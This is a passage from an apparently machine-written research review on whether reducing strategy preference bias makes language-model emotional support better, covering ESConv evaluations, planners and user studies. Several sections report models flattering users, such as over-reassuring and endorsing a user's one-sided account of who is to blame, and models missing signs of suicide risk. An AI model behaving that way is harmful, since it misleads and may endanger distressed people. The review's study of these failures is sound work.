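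## Whether less bias makes for better emotional support

Lowering $B$ is worth the effort only if help-seekers get better support as a result. Kang and colleagues argue that they do, for these reasons:

1. Each stage of a conversation calls for different strategies.
2. A model that favours a few strategies will therefore do badly in some stages.
3. Bad replies in those stages harm the help-seeker.

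If all this is true, a less biased model should give better support, or at least do less harm. Kang and colleagues consider avoiding poor support more important than giving good support.

### From uneven choices to harm

The human supporters in ESConv did change strategies as conversations went on. The table gives the percentage of turns that used each strategy in Kang and colleagues' test set, leaving out the catch-all "others":

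| Strategy | Exploration | Comforting | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 24.8 | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | 16.8 | 9.6 | 4.5 |
| Reflection of feelings | 16.8 | 18.3 | 6.3 |
| Affirmation and reassurance | 7.6 | 24.1 | 21.1 |
| Providing suggestions | 8.4 | 8.5 | 24.4 |
| Information | 6.5 | 6.5 | 18.5 |
| Self-disclosure | 16.8 | 20.1 | 15.4 |

These differences are a matter of degree. Three quarters of the exploration turns used something other than a question, and self-disclosure was common throughout. The way Kang and colleagues assigned stages also exaggerates the differences. The table shows which strategies crowdworkers used, and these may not be the ones that helped.

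The evidence better supports the idea that a skewed model does badly in some stages. GPT-4, with a $B$ of 1.35, had a weighted F1 of 11.23 in exploration and 21.04 in action, while LLaMA2-70B, with a $B$ of 0.47, scored between 15.82 and 19.12 in every stage. Across the ten combinations of model and prompt that Kang and colleagues tested, the correlation between $B$ and the gap between best and worst stage works out to 0.77. Part of that correlation is expected because both numbers are calculated from the same mismatches with the human labels. GPT-4 with two examples is one exception, with a $B$ of only 0.90 and the widest gap of all.

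The claim about harm has the least evidence. Kang and colleagues cite a handbook chapter by the communication researcher Brant Burleson for the view that poor support can make a stressful situation worse and contribute to psychological, relational and physical problems. This is a reason to worry about bad replies in general, but it doesn't show that reassuring someone too early has these effects.

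Kang and colleagues had people score replies out of 5, and they treat any reply scoring below 3 as one that could worsen the person's distress. But they don't report how many of the poor replies fell in each stage, so their results can't show whether they occurred in the stages the argument implies.

### What the raters preferred

Kang and colleagues wrote their criteria with four psychologists. Acceptance measures whether the help-seeker would take the reply without discomfort or resistance. Effectiveness measures whether it would improve their feelings or attitude. Sensitivity measures whether it takes account of their mood, needs and circumstances. The "satisfaction" figures are the average of these three scores.

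Three crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each item from a sample of 100 dialogues. In one test, they compared a reply from plain ChatGPT with one from ChatGPT plus one of the methods. In another, they scored replies from 1 to 5. The table combines the satisfaction results with the bias and accuracy scores. "Poor" is the percentage of replies that scored below 3.

| Method | $B$ | Accuracy | Win (%) | Tie (%) | Loss (%) | Poor (%) |
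|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ChatGPT | 1.38 | 13.50 | – | – | – | 16.7 |
| Direct-Refine | 1.60 | 13.40 | – | – | – | 21.2 |
| Self-Refine | 1.53 | 12.37 | 50.5 | 25.0 | 24.5 | 17.4 |
| COMET | 0.95 | 12.78 | 52.1 | 27.4 | 20.5 | – |
| Four examples | 0.82 | 16.91 | 57.2 | 24.6 | 18.2 | – |
| Strategy planner | 0.36 | 21.09 | 61.1 | 13.9 | 25.0 | 8.0 |
| Oracle strategy | 0 | 100 | – | – | – | 3.8 |

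(The oracle strategy is the one the human supporter used, so its $B$ and accuracy are perfect by definition.)

The results appear to be good evidence that less bias makes for better emotional support. The lower a method's $B$, the more often its replies beat plain ChatGPT's, and the planner halved the share of poor replies. Kang and colleagues conclude that reducing the bias is crucial for effective support.

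The Self-Refine results count against that conclusion. Self-Refine raised bias and lowered accuracy, yet the raters still preferred its replies by two to one. They must have been responding to something other than strategy choice, perhaps warmer or more careful wording. Any method that makes ChatGPT reconsider or elaborate might get a similar boost, in which case beating plain ChatGPT would be weak evidence that reducing bias helps.

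A fairer test compares two methods with similar accuracy but different bias, and Kang and colleagues cite COMET and Self-Refine as an example. COMET's win rate was only 1.6 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance with samples of this size. COMET also added information about the help-seeker, which could have improved the replies without any change in strategy.

The ranking also depends on how one treats ties. The planner had both the most wins and the most losses. Excluding ties, the four-example prompt won 76% of its comparisons, COMET 72%, the planner 71% and Self-Refine 67%. The planner therefore ranks third of four, although it has by far the lowest bias.

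The planner's result may also come from very few comparisons. Its percentages for acceptance, effectiveness and sensitivity are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests 24 judgements, while those for the other methods fit 68, 96 and 99. If so, the planner beat plain ChatGPT 17 to 4 on acceptance, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. It won 13 to 7 on effectiveness, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

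The scores for poor replies fit Kang and colleagues' argument better than the win rates do. Self-Refine beat plain ChatGPT in direct comparison but produced slightly more poor replies, so it may have improved ordinary replies without improving the worst ones. Direct-Refine had almost the same accuracy as plain ChatGPT, but a higher $B$ and more poor replies. If bias matters, it may mainly affect how often replies are poor. But the difference between 16.7% and 21.2% is small for about 100 replies per method, and revision changes the wording as well as the strategy.

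The drop with the planner is larger, from 16.7% to 8.0%, but accuracy also rose by more than half while $B$ fell by three quarters. So the planner might have helped by spreading its choices more evenly or by choosing better.

### What a perfect choice of strategy achieves

Before testing any of these methods, Kang and colleagues had people rate replies written with no strategy, with a random one, with the model's own choice and with the oracle strategy. These are the average satisfaction scores out of 5:

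| Strategy given to the model | ChatGPT | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.94 | 3.80 |
| Random | 3.92 | 3.87 |
| The model's own choice | 4.00 | 3.89 |
| The human supporter's | 4.06 | 4.02 |

With perfect choices of strategy, ChatGPT's average score rose by 0.12 and its share of poor replies fell from 16.7% to 3.8%. These results are compatible, because if 13 replies in 100 each improved by one point and the rest stayed the same, the average would rise by 0.13. Strategy may make a large difference to only a few replies.

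The 3.8% that remained poor show a limit of the whole approach. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT sometimes wrote a bad reply even when it had the right strategy.

Balance seems to help very little when strategies are chosen without attention to the help-seeker. In the row for random strategies, the choices are more even than ChatGPT's own, with a $B$ of at most about 0.9 compared with 1.38, yet satisfaction is slightly lower. Liu and colleagues' experiment with two chatbots gives a clearer result. People preferred the chatbot that chose strategies based on the conversation to the one that drew them at random in human proportions, which means a $B$ of about 0.

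Agreement with the human label can't fully explain the drop in poor replies either. The planner achieved about two thirds of the oracle's reduction, although it usually chose a different strategy from the human. One explanation is that several strategies are acceptable at most points, and the planner mainly avoided the unacceptable ones. That would be consistent with Kang and colleagues' argument, since a model that reassures at every turn will sometimes do so when it shouldn't.

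Zhang and colleagues provide another measure of how much a good choice of strategy helps. They used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to score the empathy of replies from 0 to 5. Their two-model system based on Llama scored 2.64 with its own planner and 2.90 with the oracle strategy. Training the writer on comparisons, with the oracle strategy in both cases, raised the score from 2.71 to 2.90, so wording mattered about as much as strategy.

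An experiment could separate the effects of bias and accuracy by comparing two planners that choose the wrong strategy equally often, one erring towards reassurance and the other spreading its mistakes across strategies. Researchers could attach both to the same writer and have people hold a whole conversation with each. None of the human evaluations described here does this.

### Later comparisons

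Three later groups also found that people preferred the replies of their less biased systems.

Zhao and colleagues had three crowdworkers compare 100 replies from a model trained on comparisons with replies from one trained by ordinary fine-tuning. The crowdworkers favored the model trained on comparisons for satisfaction by 62.3% to 19.3%, the widest margin in any of these studies. Its training method also raised accuracy in all six settings, so, as with the planner, the preference may be due to accuracy rather than lower bias. Zhao and colleagues don't name the model whose replies the raters read. In one of the six settings, their method produced a higher $B$ than ordinary fine-tuning, so the preferred replies may not have come from a less biased model.

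Raters distinguished between replies in Zhao and colleagues' training data, giving the preferred ones an average of 3.78 for satisfaction and the rejected ones 3.28. That gap is four times the gain ChatGPT got from the oracle strategy. The preferred replies were also longer, and a judge had selected them for empathy and information as well as strategy.

Zhou and colleagues come closest to changing bias alone. On Qwen, their method cut bias by about a third compared with ordinary reinforcement learning and left accuracy almost unchanged. Raters preferred their method on satisfaction by 41.3% to 24.7%, with 34% ties. However, they don't say whether the rated replies came from Qwen or from Llama, where accuracy rose and bias fell by less.

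The sample was also small, with three raters judging each of 50 dialogues. The raters agreed closely, so their 150 judgements are only slightly more informative than 50 would be. Counted as 50 judgements, the result is roughly 21 wins to 12, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six.

Zhang and colleagues had better-qualified raters, three licensed psychology experts, judge 100 replies from DecoupledESC, the two-model system, against replies from a single model trained on the same kinds of comparison. The experts preferred DecoupledESC on fluency, professionalism, empathy and helpfulness. DecoupledESC was less biased, but it was also more accurate. The model that writes its replies had also been trained separately to avoid cold, hasty and formulaic ones, so the experts may have preferred it for its writing.

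In all of these evaluations, the raters judged written replies to someone else's problem, so they had to guess whether a stranger would feel better. Someone who has just lost a job may react to "You've got this!" differently from a crowdworker rating the reply.

Rating single replies may also hide the main harm of bias. ESConv's human supporters wrote the earlier turns in Kang and colleagues' test dialogues, so raters never saw ChatGPT reassure the same person five times in a row. A reassuring reply can look good when it follows four varied human messages. The human evaluations may therefore understate the benefit of a more balanced model.

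### Errors that the bias score doesn't count

Zhang and colleagues also looked for five types of error in the replies, which they defined with three psychologists. Most of the examples below come from replies that their fine-tuned models wrote for ESConv conversations.

| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy mismatch | The strategy doesn't suit the person's state or situation | Someone asks how the supporter stays motivated, and the model chooses to ask a question |
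| Lack of empathy | The reply doesn't recognise what the person feels | Someone has slid back into depression since they stopped writing, and the model talks about how writing helps it |
| Early emotion shift | The reply moves on before acknowledging the feeling | Someone who lost their job hears that they need to "make a plan" |
| Template response | The reply would fit almost anyone | A man was earning money for his girlfriend's gift when she left him, and the model is "sorry to hear that" |
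| Emotion misread | The reply names the wrong feeling | Someone is angry, and the model tells them not to be sad |

Only strategy mismatch directly concerns the model's choice of strategy. An early shift often involves a badly timed suggestion, but the other errors can occur with any strategy, including the right one. In the depression example, the human supporter suggested that the person start writing again and show the work to somebody they trust. The model's reply covered the same subject but didn't respond to the person's particular situation.

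A language model, prompted with the definitions and brief examples, then sorted the systems' replies by error. DecoupledESC did best, but only 27% of its replies were free of errors, even though it had almost no measurable strategy bias. The models with ordinary fine-tuning averaged about 20%.

This looks much worse than the 8% of poor replies that Kang and colleagues found for their planner, but the two studies used different standards. Kang and colleagues' crowdworkers gave an overall score, and a slightly formulaic reply could easily get a 3, whereas Zhang and colleagues used a classifier to detect faults. They also ran it on conversations that ESConv's creators had rejected as failures, but they give no figure for good human supporters, who might not score 100% either.

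Their other scores include a case where bias and quality moved in opposite directions. GPT-4.1 mini rated each version of Llama 3.1-8B from 0 to 5:

| Version | $B$ | Fluency | Professionalism | Empathy | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.03 | 4.35 | 3.21 | 2.36 | 1.76 |
| SFT | 0.26 | 3.31 | 2.52 | 2.22 | 2.06 |
| SFT and DPO, one model | 0.28 | 3.41 | 2.79 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
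| DecoupledESC | 0.15 | 3.81 | 2.73 | 2.64 | 2.17 |

Supervised fine-tuning cut Llama's bias by three quarters, but three of the model's four quality scores fell. One likely reason is that it learned to imitate the writing of ESConv's crowdworkers as well as their choice of strategies. On Qwen, fine-tuning cut the bias even more and raised every score except fluency, so lower bias doesn't generally mean worse replies, but $B$ can't be used as a measure of quality.

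The quality scores are also flawed. Under the helpfulness instructions, the judge considers the number of recommendations in a reply, so a well-timed question would score badly. The human replies in Zhang and colleagues' training pairs averaged only about 3 for helpfulness.

### The view that balance is a poor stand-in for good support

Help-seekers see only the replies to their own problem, not how a model distributes its strategies over thousands of conversations. Perhaps people like being understood, validated and advised. If so, a model that does these things well every time already gives good support, and making it behave more like a varied group of crowdworkers could make it worse.

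The best evidence for this comes from *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), which used 101 Reddit posts from people looking for support. Hired writers with a background in psychology and three models replied to the posts, and other people rated the replies for empathy. The human replies averaged 3.71, while each model's replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. Length doesn't explain the difference, since the replies from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 were much shorter than the human ones.

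The models did this with a narrow range of tactics. Gueorguieva and colleagues labelled each phrase with one of ten tactics, which are similar to ESConv's strategies. The models' replies typically restated the problem and validated the feeling, then alternated between advice or information and encouragement. A pattern of this kind matched 83% to 90% of the models' replies and 40% of the human ones. On a second set of 1,000 posts, with newer models, it matched 60% to 83% of the models' replies and 6% of popular Reddit comments.

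Questions appeared in only 1% to 11% of the models' replies to the first set of posts. By Kang and colleagues' reasoning, this should have made the replies worse. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest instead that people like the replies because of the template. The preference is well established. They cite one review in which all 19 measured effects favoured AI replies for empathy, and another in which 13 of 15 studies did.

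Clinical trials give the rival view some indirect support. The chatbot Woebot delivered cognitive behavioural therapy through a structured program rather than open-ended conversation, and a two-week randomised trial found a reduction in users' self-reported symptoms of depression. Gueorguieva and colleagues also cite a trial in which a therapy chatbot based on generative AI appeared to reduce symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Unlike any of the studies of strategy bias, these trials measured changes in users. They can't show whether a more even mix of strategies would have helped more, but Woebot evidently helped even with a structured program.

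The ratings of Reddit replies are weaker evidence against Kang and colleagues than they seem. Each reply is a single message, so the supporter can't ask a question and use the answer. They have to guess what is wrong and say everything at once, which favours a template that covers several tactics. The models used about five different tactics per reply, as many as the hired writers. Each reader therefore got some variety, and the sameness only appears when many replies are compared. In a conversation, one person would get the same template repeatedly.

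### What untrained raters miss

A more basic objection is that people can like a reply that isn't good for them. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.6 and 2,991 Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post in three ways: with no special instructions, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist.

Chi and colleagues distinguish between soothing, which comforts the person, reframing, which offers another way to see the situation, and endorsing, which agrees with the person's account of who or what is to blame. Suppose someone says the neighbours gossip about them out of cruelty. Replying "That must be painful" would be soothing, while replying "They sound like awful people" would endorse a claim the model can't verify.

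Both roles made the replies more soothing. The friend also endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite. Chi and colleagues compare the friend's style to co-rumination, in which friends support each other by going over a problem repeatedly and end up feeling worse.

They then showed 94 adults a post with all three replies. On a scale from 0 to 4, the adults rated the replies about equally helpful, at 2.73 for the plain version, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. When asked to look for endorsement, a majority of the raters found it in only 18 of the 30 places where two clinically trained annotators had both marked it. So the helpfulness ratings barely reflected a difference that could matter a great deal to someone in a dispute with their family.

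This is the best available reply to the rival view because it undermines the ratings that the view depends on, but it has limits. With 30 cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The trained annotators often disagreed with each other about endorsement. Endorsement is also sometimes appropriate, for instance when someone has been treated unfairly. Chi and colleagues didn't measure whether endorsement made anyone feel worse, and their raters weren't in distress.

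The same finding weakens Kang and colleagues' evidence. They also relied on crowdworkers, as did Zhao and colleagues, and those raters may have missed the same things. If so, their ratings can't show that a model gives good support, whether it favors a few strategies or balances them.

Lowering $B$ also wouldn't deal with endorsement, which can appear under almost any strategy label. ESConv's human supporters do it too. In the conversation about the man who was saving for a gift, the supporter called the girlfriend "a bit immature" after hearing only one side of the break-up. A model could match that supporter's strategy at every turn, and so score a perfect 0 for bias, while learning to say the same thing.

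## Whether the gains hold in newer models, long conversations and real use

Researchers have tested most remedies for strategy preference bias on models with seven to nine billion parameters. Typically the model writes only the next reply in a conversation between people. Someone who turns to a commercial chatbot is probably talking to a much larger model, which has also written all the earlier replies on its side of the conversation.

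### Newer models

The most detailed measurement of recent frontier models comes from psychotherapy rather than everyday support. In *Move by Move*, Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) at Sword Health, a health company, compared Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra with human therapists. They sorted therapists' turns into ten "moves", which resemble support strategies, and a turn could contain more than one. A language model labelled the turns and agreed with five licensed psychologists about as well as the psychologists agreed with each other.

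In one test, the models wrote the therapist's next turn at each point in a human session. In another, each model led whole sessions with a client played by GPT-5.2. The table gives the percentage of turns that contained each move, averaged over the three models. "Shared understanding" covers reflecting, validating and paraphrasing.

| Move | Human therapists | Models continuing human sessions | Models leading their own sessions |
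|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 27.4 | 64.4 | 46.0 |
| Shared understanding | 56.6 | 18.2 | 44.8 |
| Interpretation | 3.4 | 1.6 | 14.3 |
| Action planning | 4.3 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| Skill building | 8.3 | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| Explaining how a problem works | 5.4 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

Kang and colleagues found almost the reverse with GPT-4, which asked a question in 1.4% of turns and reassured in 60%. Baldo and colleagues suggest that the way developers train models as assistants may explain the excess of questions.

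Their own prompt is at least as likely a cause. It limits each turn to two sentences and one thing, and allows a turn to be a single question with no preamble. It also instructs the model to dig into specifics and not to sound like a therapist performing empathy. A model that followed these instructions would ask many questions and reflect very little. Gong and colleagues told their models to validate feelings, and those models mostly validated. The direction of a recent model's bias may therefore depend as much on its instructions as on its training.

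Training that teaches a model to ask more and reassure less would have helped GPT-4, but it would push these three models further from the human therapists. Training pairs built from one model's mistakes, such as those used for DecoupledESC, might need rebuilding for every new model, and perhaps for every new prompt.

Baldo and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no training. They gave the models each move as a tool, a function that a model can call, and required at least one call before every reply. For comparison, they put the same descriptions of the moves in the prompt without the tools. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between each model's use of the moves and the human therapists'.

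| Model | No list of moves | Moves described in the prompt | Moves as tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.49 | 9.17 | 7.53 |
| GLM 5.2 | 4.75 | 4.59 | 2.84 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 9.26 | 8.07 | 2.18 |

The descriptions alone barely helped, while the tools cut the average difference by almost half. Both versions gave the models the same information, so the benefit probably came from having to commit to a move before writing. The models' choices became somewhat better as well as more varied. When a model had four tries at a turn, at least one matched the human's move, as labeled by most of the psychologists, 63% of the time with tools and 55% without.

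This complicates the case for outside guidance, since the model still made the choice itself. It also differs from the DecoupledESC experiments, where adding a separate planning step to small untrained models lowered $B$ slightly for Qwen and raised it for Llama. Larger models may make better use of such a step, but the tasks differ too much to be sure.

Baldo and colleagues, *HEART*, and Gong and colleagues don't report $B$ for the newer models. Their results therefore can't show whether these models are more or less biased than GPT-4.1, which had a $B$ of 1.38 in Huang and colleagues' test.

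Small models trained on labelled data still predict the strategies ESConv's supporters used better than large models with prompts alone. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B in the ordinary way, with one strategy per reply, and it matched the human's exact sequence of strategies in 25.21% of turns. Their best version, which reasoned before replying and was also trained with reinforcement learning, reached 33.53%. Qwen3-235B, the best of the three large models they prompted, reached 15.15%.

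But a newer model probably should not imitate those supporters. In *HEART*'s ranking of replies, the original ESConv replies came last, below all 16 models and the best of the people who wrote new replies for the benchmark. The raters judged whole replies, so they may have disliked the crowdworkers' wording more than their strategies. Some of the researchers work at Hippocratic AI, whose model came second, though this wouldn't explain why the ESConv replies did so badly. If a model already writes better replies than the crowdworkers, fine-tuning it on their messages could make its replies worse. Training a planner only on their choices of strategy would avoid that risk.

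*EmoHarbor* (2026), a benchmark that simulates what each user privately thinks and feels, found that models specialised for emotional support struggled too, and that their improvements did not generalise well to support tailored to one person.

### Whether a prompted strategy keeps its influence

A planner usually gives its chosen strategy as an instruction in the prompt. Madani and Srihari (2025), in *Steering Conversational Large Language Models for Long Emotional Support Conversations*, noticed that the model's replies became generic as a conversation got longer, whatever strategy the prompt named.

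They looked for the cause in the model's attention. For each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model writes, it gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Let $\bar{a}_{r,l}$ be the weight that token $r$ of the reply gives to token $l$ of the prompt, averaged over all parts of the model that calculate such weights. If the strategy instruction has $K$ tokens and the reply has $R$, then strategy-relevant attention is

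$$\text{SRA} = \frac{1}{K R}\sum_{r}\sum_{l} \bar{a}_{r,l}$$

where $l$ runs over the tokens of the instruction. It is the average weight that the reply gives to each token of the strategy.

Madani and Srihari cut off ESConv conversations at points between the 6th and 24th turns and had three sizes of Llama 2 write the next message with an assigned strategy. The standard prompt put the strategy in the system message, before the whole conversation. With this layout, SRA fell steadily as the conversation grew longer.

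Some of that fall occurs because attention is divided among more tokens. If a model spread its attention evenly over 500 tokens, each would get 0.002, and over 1,000 tokens each would get 0.001. SRA would halve even though the strategy tokens still got as much attention as any others. A falling SRA is therefore weak evidence that its instructions are having less effect on the model.

The comparison between layouts is stronger evidence because the conversation is the same length in each. In one layout, Madani and Srihari moved most of the conversation into the system message, put the strategy after it, and left only the latest message in the dialogue. Of the seven layouts they tested, this one had the highest SRA for all three models, and its SRA fell only slightly as conversations grew.

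Higher attention was also associated with better use of the strategy. Two annotators compared pairs of replies that had the same assigned strategy but different layouts, and judged which reply followed the strategy better. Their scores correlated with the difference in SRA at 0.80 and 0.82. The annotators were two of the paper's authors, so an independent check would be more convincing. A simple program could also guess the assigned strategy more accurately from replies written with the high-attention layouts.

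Anyone using a planner can benefit from two easy steps: putting the strategy near the end of the prompt, and checking that replies late in a conversation still follow it. $B$ and strategy accuracy don't measure whether replies follow the strategy. Madani and Srihari assigned the strategies, so they had neither measure to report. Their results come from models released in 2023, and they warn that the best prompt layout may be specific to those models.

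### Conversations that the model leads

The strategies models use also depend on who wrote the earlier turns. In Baldo and colleagues' sessions, the models used skill building in 7.6% of turns when they continued a human therapist's session and in 0.3% when they led their own. They would continue a breathing exercise or role play that a human had started, but they hardly ever started one themselves. Even with the tools, the rate in model-led sessions reached only 1.9%.

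Most published bias scores come from the usual ESConv test, in which the model continues a conversation where a human supporter has already used varied strategies. The model's choices may therefore look more human than they would if it had led the conversation from the start.

Models can also get the timing of a strategy wrong. Baldo and colleagues describe sessions in which a human therapist proposed a plan, spent about 60 turns exploring other things and came back to planning near the end. In a session led by GLM 5.2, the model returned to planning five times between 53% and 69% of the way through, settling on a ten-minute sketch on Tuesday and a call to the doctor on Wednesday.

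The Affective Flow model tries to teach a supporter how strategies should follow one another. Zou and colleagues search through simulated conversations and give each point $s$ a value $F(s)$, which they call its flow and which represents how much reward the later turns can bring. If $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the model picks strategy $a_i$ at point $s_i$, then training aims for

$$F(s_n) = F(s_m)\prod_{i=m}^{n-1}\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

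for every stretch of conversation from point $m$ to a later point $n$. The loss takes the logarithm of both sides and squares the difference.

Suppose the flow is 10 at the start, 4 after the supporter asks a question, and 3 after the supporter then reflects the answer. The model should ask with probability 0.4 and then reflect with probability 0.75. If it currently asks with probability 0.1 but reflects with the correct probability, the one-step stretch has an error of $\log 4$. The two-step stretch has the same error, because its probability should be 0.3 but is 0.075. The early mistake therefore counts in both stretches, and would count again in every longer stretch that includes it. A conversation with ten supporter turns has 55 such stretches, so what happens late in the conversation affects the early choices.

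On ESConv, the trained model matched the label in 65.10% of turns. When Zou and colleagues removed the flow rule, macro F1 fell from 63.58 to 55.07 and the wording of the replies became less varied, so the rule contributed something beyond the search.

The expanded test raised EmoDynamiX's macro F1 from 27.70 in Wan and colleagues' own experiments to 60.12 in Zou and colleagues'.

The model's training also relies on a simulated help-seeker, which carries the risks that Huang and colleagues describe. In use, the model simulates the next few turns for several strategies and chooses the first step of the most promising path, so an unrealistic simulated user could skew its choices then as well as in training.

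### Inferring an intention and dividing the work

Two other recent systems give the supporter more to consider before it picks a strategy. Zhang, Wang and Jin (2025) argue in *IntentionESC* that supporters choose badly when they aren't clear about their goal. If someone has just lost a job, a supporter who wants them to feel understood will probably reassure them, while one who wants to fix the problem quickly may tell them to start applying for jobs.

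Their model works in four steps:

1. It describes the help-seeker's problem, feelings and needs, and how the two people are getting on.
2. It infers what the supporter should be trying to do. The twelve possible intentions, adapted from research on therapists, include clarifying, giving hope and encouraging self-control.
3. It picks a strategy that serves the intention.
4. It writes the reply.

GPT-4 wrote the training examples by adding the first two steps to ESConv conversations. It chose each intention from those compatible with the human supporter's strategy, so the strategy helped determine the intention in the training data. The trained model has to do the reverse and use the intention to choose the strategy. Zhang, Wang and Jin also acknowledge that any imbalance in the human labels carries over to the intentions.

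Zhang, Wang and Jin report neither strategy accuracy nor $B$, only rankings of the replies. In a test with five versions of Llama 3.1-8B, where 1 is the best rank, the version trained to reply without any reasoning had an average rank of 2.72 for empathy. Training with the full chain of reasoning worsened the rank to 3.29. They suspected that the long reasoning kept the model from learning the last steps well, so they added training examples with only a strategy and a reply. The average rank then improved to 2.60, slightly better than with no reasoning, though some of that gain may come from having more training examples. The model was weakest at the last step, writing the reply, which sometimes didn't fit the strategy it had chosen.

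*Simulating Human-Like Counseling* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes CADSS, a system that divides the work between four agents. A profiler collects facts about the person, a summariser condenses the conversation and infers the person's emotional state, a planner picks the strategy, and a supporter writes the reply. All but the summariser are fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

Most of CADSS's strategy accuracy comes from its planner. The full system matched 46.26% of the strategy labels on ESConv, and it matched 45.53% without the profiler and summariser, so those two agents added less than one percentage point. This fits the earlier evidence that strategy accuracy comes mainly from training on labels.

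The table shows what each group measured on ESConv. Two of the tests included GPT-4o without special training, so its scores give some idea of how hard those two tests were.

| System | Labels matched (%) | GPT-4o on the same test (%) | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective Flow | 65.10 | 58.41 | Not reported |
| CADSS | 46.26 | 23.72 | Not reported |
| IntentionESC | Not reported | Not tested | Not reported |

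CADSS scores lower but leads GPT-4o by a much wider margin. None of the three groups measured strategy preference bias, so a higher match rate is the only sign that these systems might reduce it.

### Other languages and cultures

Shi and colleagues also built a Chinese dataset of 68,136 conversations. They started from 130 real counselling dialogues, used language models to write many more, and had experts revise some of them. CADSS matched 80.98% of the strategy labels in this dataset, a far higher share than on ESConv.

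We can't infer much about Chinese speakers from the difference, because GPT-4o planned the sequence of strategies for the generated conversations and, as with ExTES, a model's choices are easier to predict than a crowdworker's. Comforting and encouraging was the most common strategy in the Chinese dataset, but this isn't good evidence of what Chinese help-seekers prefer, because the same models that favour reassurance in English helped to write the dataset.

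The result shows that a planner can learn strategies in another language when it has labels in that language, but not that a mix of strategies learned from English conversations would suit people elsewhere. *HEART* says it has the same limit, since its conversations are mostly in English and follow Western norms for expressing emotion. Using $B$ in any other setting would impose those norms there, because its standard comes from one group of crowdworkers. A model could have a $B$ close to 0 on ESConv and still ask more personal questions than people in another culture would welcome.

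### Tests with help-seekers

In a test that most groups have not run, Shi and colleagues recruited 50 Chinese undergraduates who had recently been in emotional distress and had them bring a problem to CADSS, GPT-4o and CKPI, an earlier support model. The students then voted for the best system on each quality.

| Quality | CADSS | GPT-4o | CKPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 31 | 17 | 2 |
| Helpfulness | 25 | 18 | 7 |
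| Empathy | 22 | 17 | 11 |
| Understanding | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| Informativeness | 16 | 25 | 9 |

These students judged replies to their own problems, so their votes are more relevant than crowdworkers' ratings of replies to strangers. But few students voted. If those who chose CADSS or GPT-4o overall had no real preference between the two, a gap this large would still occur about 6% of the time. The gap in helpfulness would occur by chance about one time in three.

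The test also can't show what the planner contributed, because CADSS differed from GPT-4o in training data, size and writing style, and the test didn't include a version of CADSS without the planner. The students voted on the replies, but Shi and colleagues did not measure whether anyone felt better afterwards.

Clinical trials measure people's symptoms, but as Baldo and colleagues point out, the results don't show how the models conducted the conversations. A useful trial would randomly assign people to the same model with or without strategy guidance, record which strategies each person received, and measure their distress some weeks later.

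Real help-seekers also resist help more than the people in most test conversations do. *HEART* included 20 conversations in which the help-seeker was angry, sceptical or openly resistant. The models tended to repeat the reassurance and problem-solving that had worked elsewhere, while the human supporters more often acknowledged the tension or set a boundary. Models that had outperformed the average person in ordinary conversations only matched the average person in these. With only 20 conversations, this result is tentative, but it suggests that repeating reassurance causes the most problems when the first attempt has failed.

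Some studies follow people who already use chatbots for support. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) interviewed 18 American adults who did so at least once a week, and had eight people keep a diary for four weeks. *A Conditional Companion* (2026) focuses on people with mental health disorders, and notes that researchers often test these systems on controlled datasets or short scripted scenarios instead of in real use. It cites an analysis of Reddit posts in which users valued chatbots because they were always available and didn't judge them. Those benefits don't depend much on how often a chatbot uses each support strategy.

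A better mix of strategies also can't settle whether heavy use is good for people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained use of AI companions predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. A supporter that asks good questions and gives good advice might help someone reconnect with their friends, or it might be so pleasant to talk to that they stop calling them, and $B$ would be the same in both cases.

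A consumer chatbot runs under its developer's system prompt, and results from a researcher's prompt may not carry over to it. Chi and colleagues changed how often GPT-5.6 endorsed the user's version of events just by asking it to act as a friend or as a therapist. A rule such as "be warm and concise" could likewise change how often a model asks questions. Developers would need to measure strategy use under the prompt they deploy, and again whenever they change it.

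### Recognising a crisis

Strategy guidance can get a model to ask before it advises, or stop it from reassuring the same person five times in a row, but it can't make the model recognise when someone is in danger. Kang and colleagues say their work does not cover recognising suicide risk, and Baldo and colleagues leave crisis management out of their analysis.

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) examines how people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns use chatbots for emotional support.

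The strategy labels are too broad to separate safe replies from unsafe ones. In a human session that Baldo and colleagues paraphrase, a client says they think about ending their life roughly once a month, and the therapist asks how they will respond when the thoughts return. The coding scheme's label for this question is "action planning", which also covers a plan to sketch for ten minutes on Tuesday. ESConv's "question" label covers both "What do you do for work?" and a direct question about suicide.

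Averages also hide rare failures. Suppose one turn in a thousand reveals a risk of suicide. A model that mishandled all of these turns would lose at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. If it still picked the same label as the human each time, neither its accuracy nor its $B$ would change.

*HEART* warns that a system may reassure someone too much when the risk is serious, or take too long to direct them to help. A model that reassures by habit is more likely to do this, so reducing this bias toward reassurance should help a little. But a model that balances its strategies well could still miss a veiled mention of suicide and respond with a thoughtful question about work.

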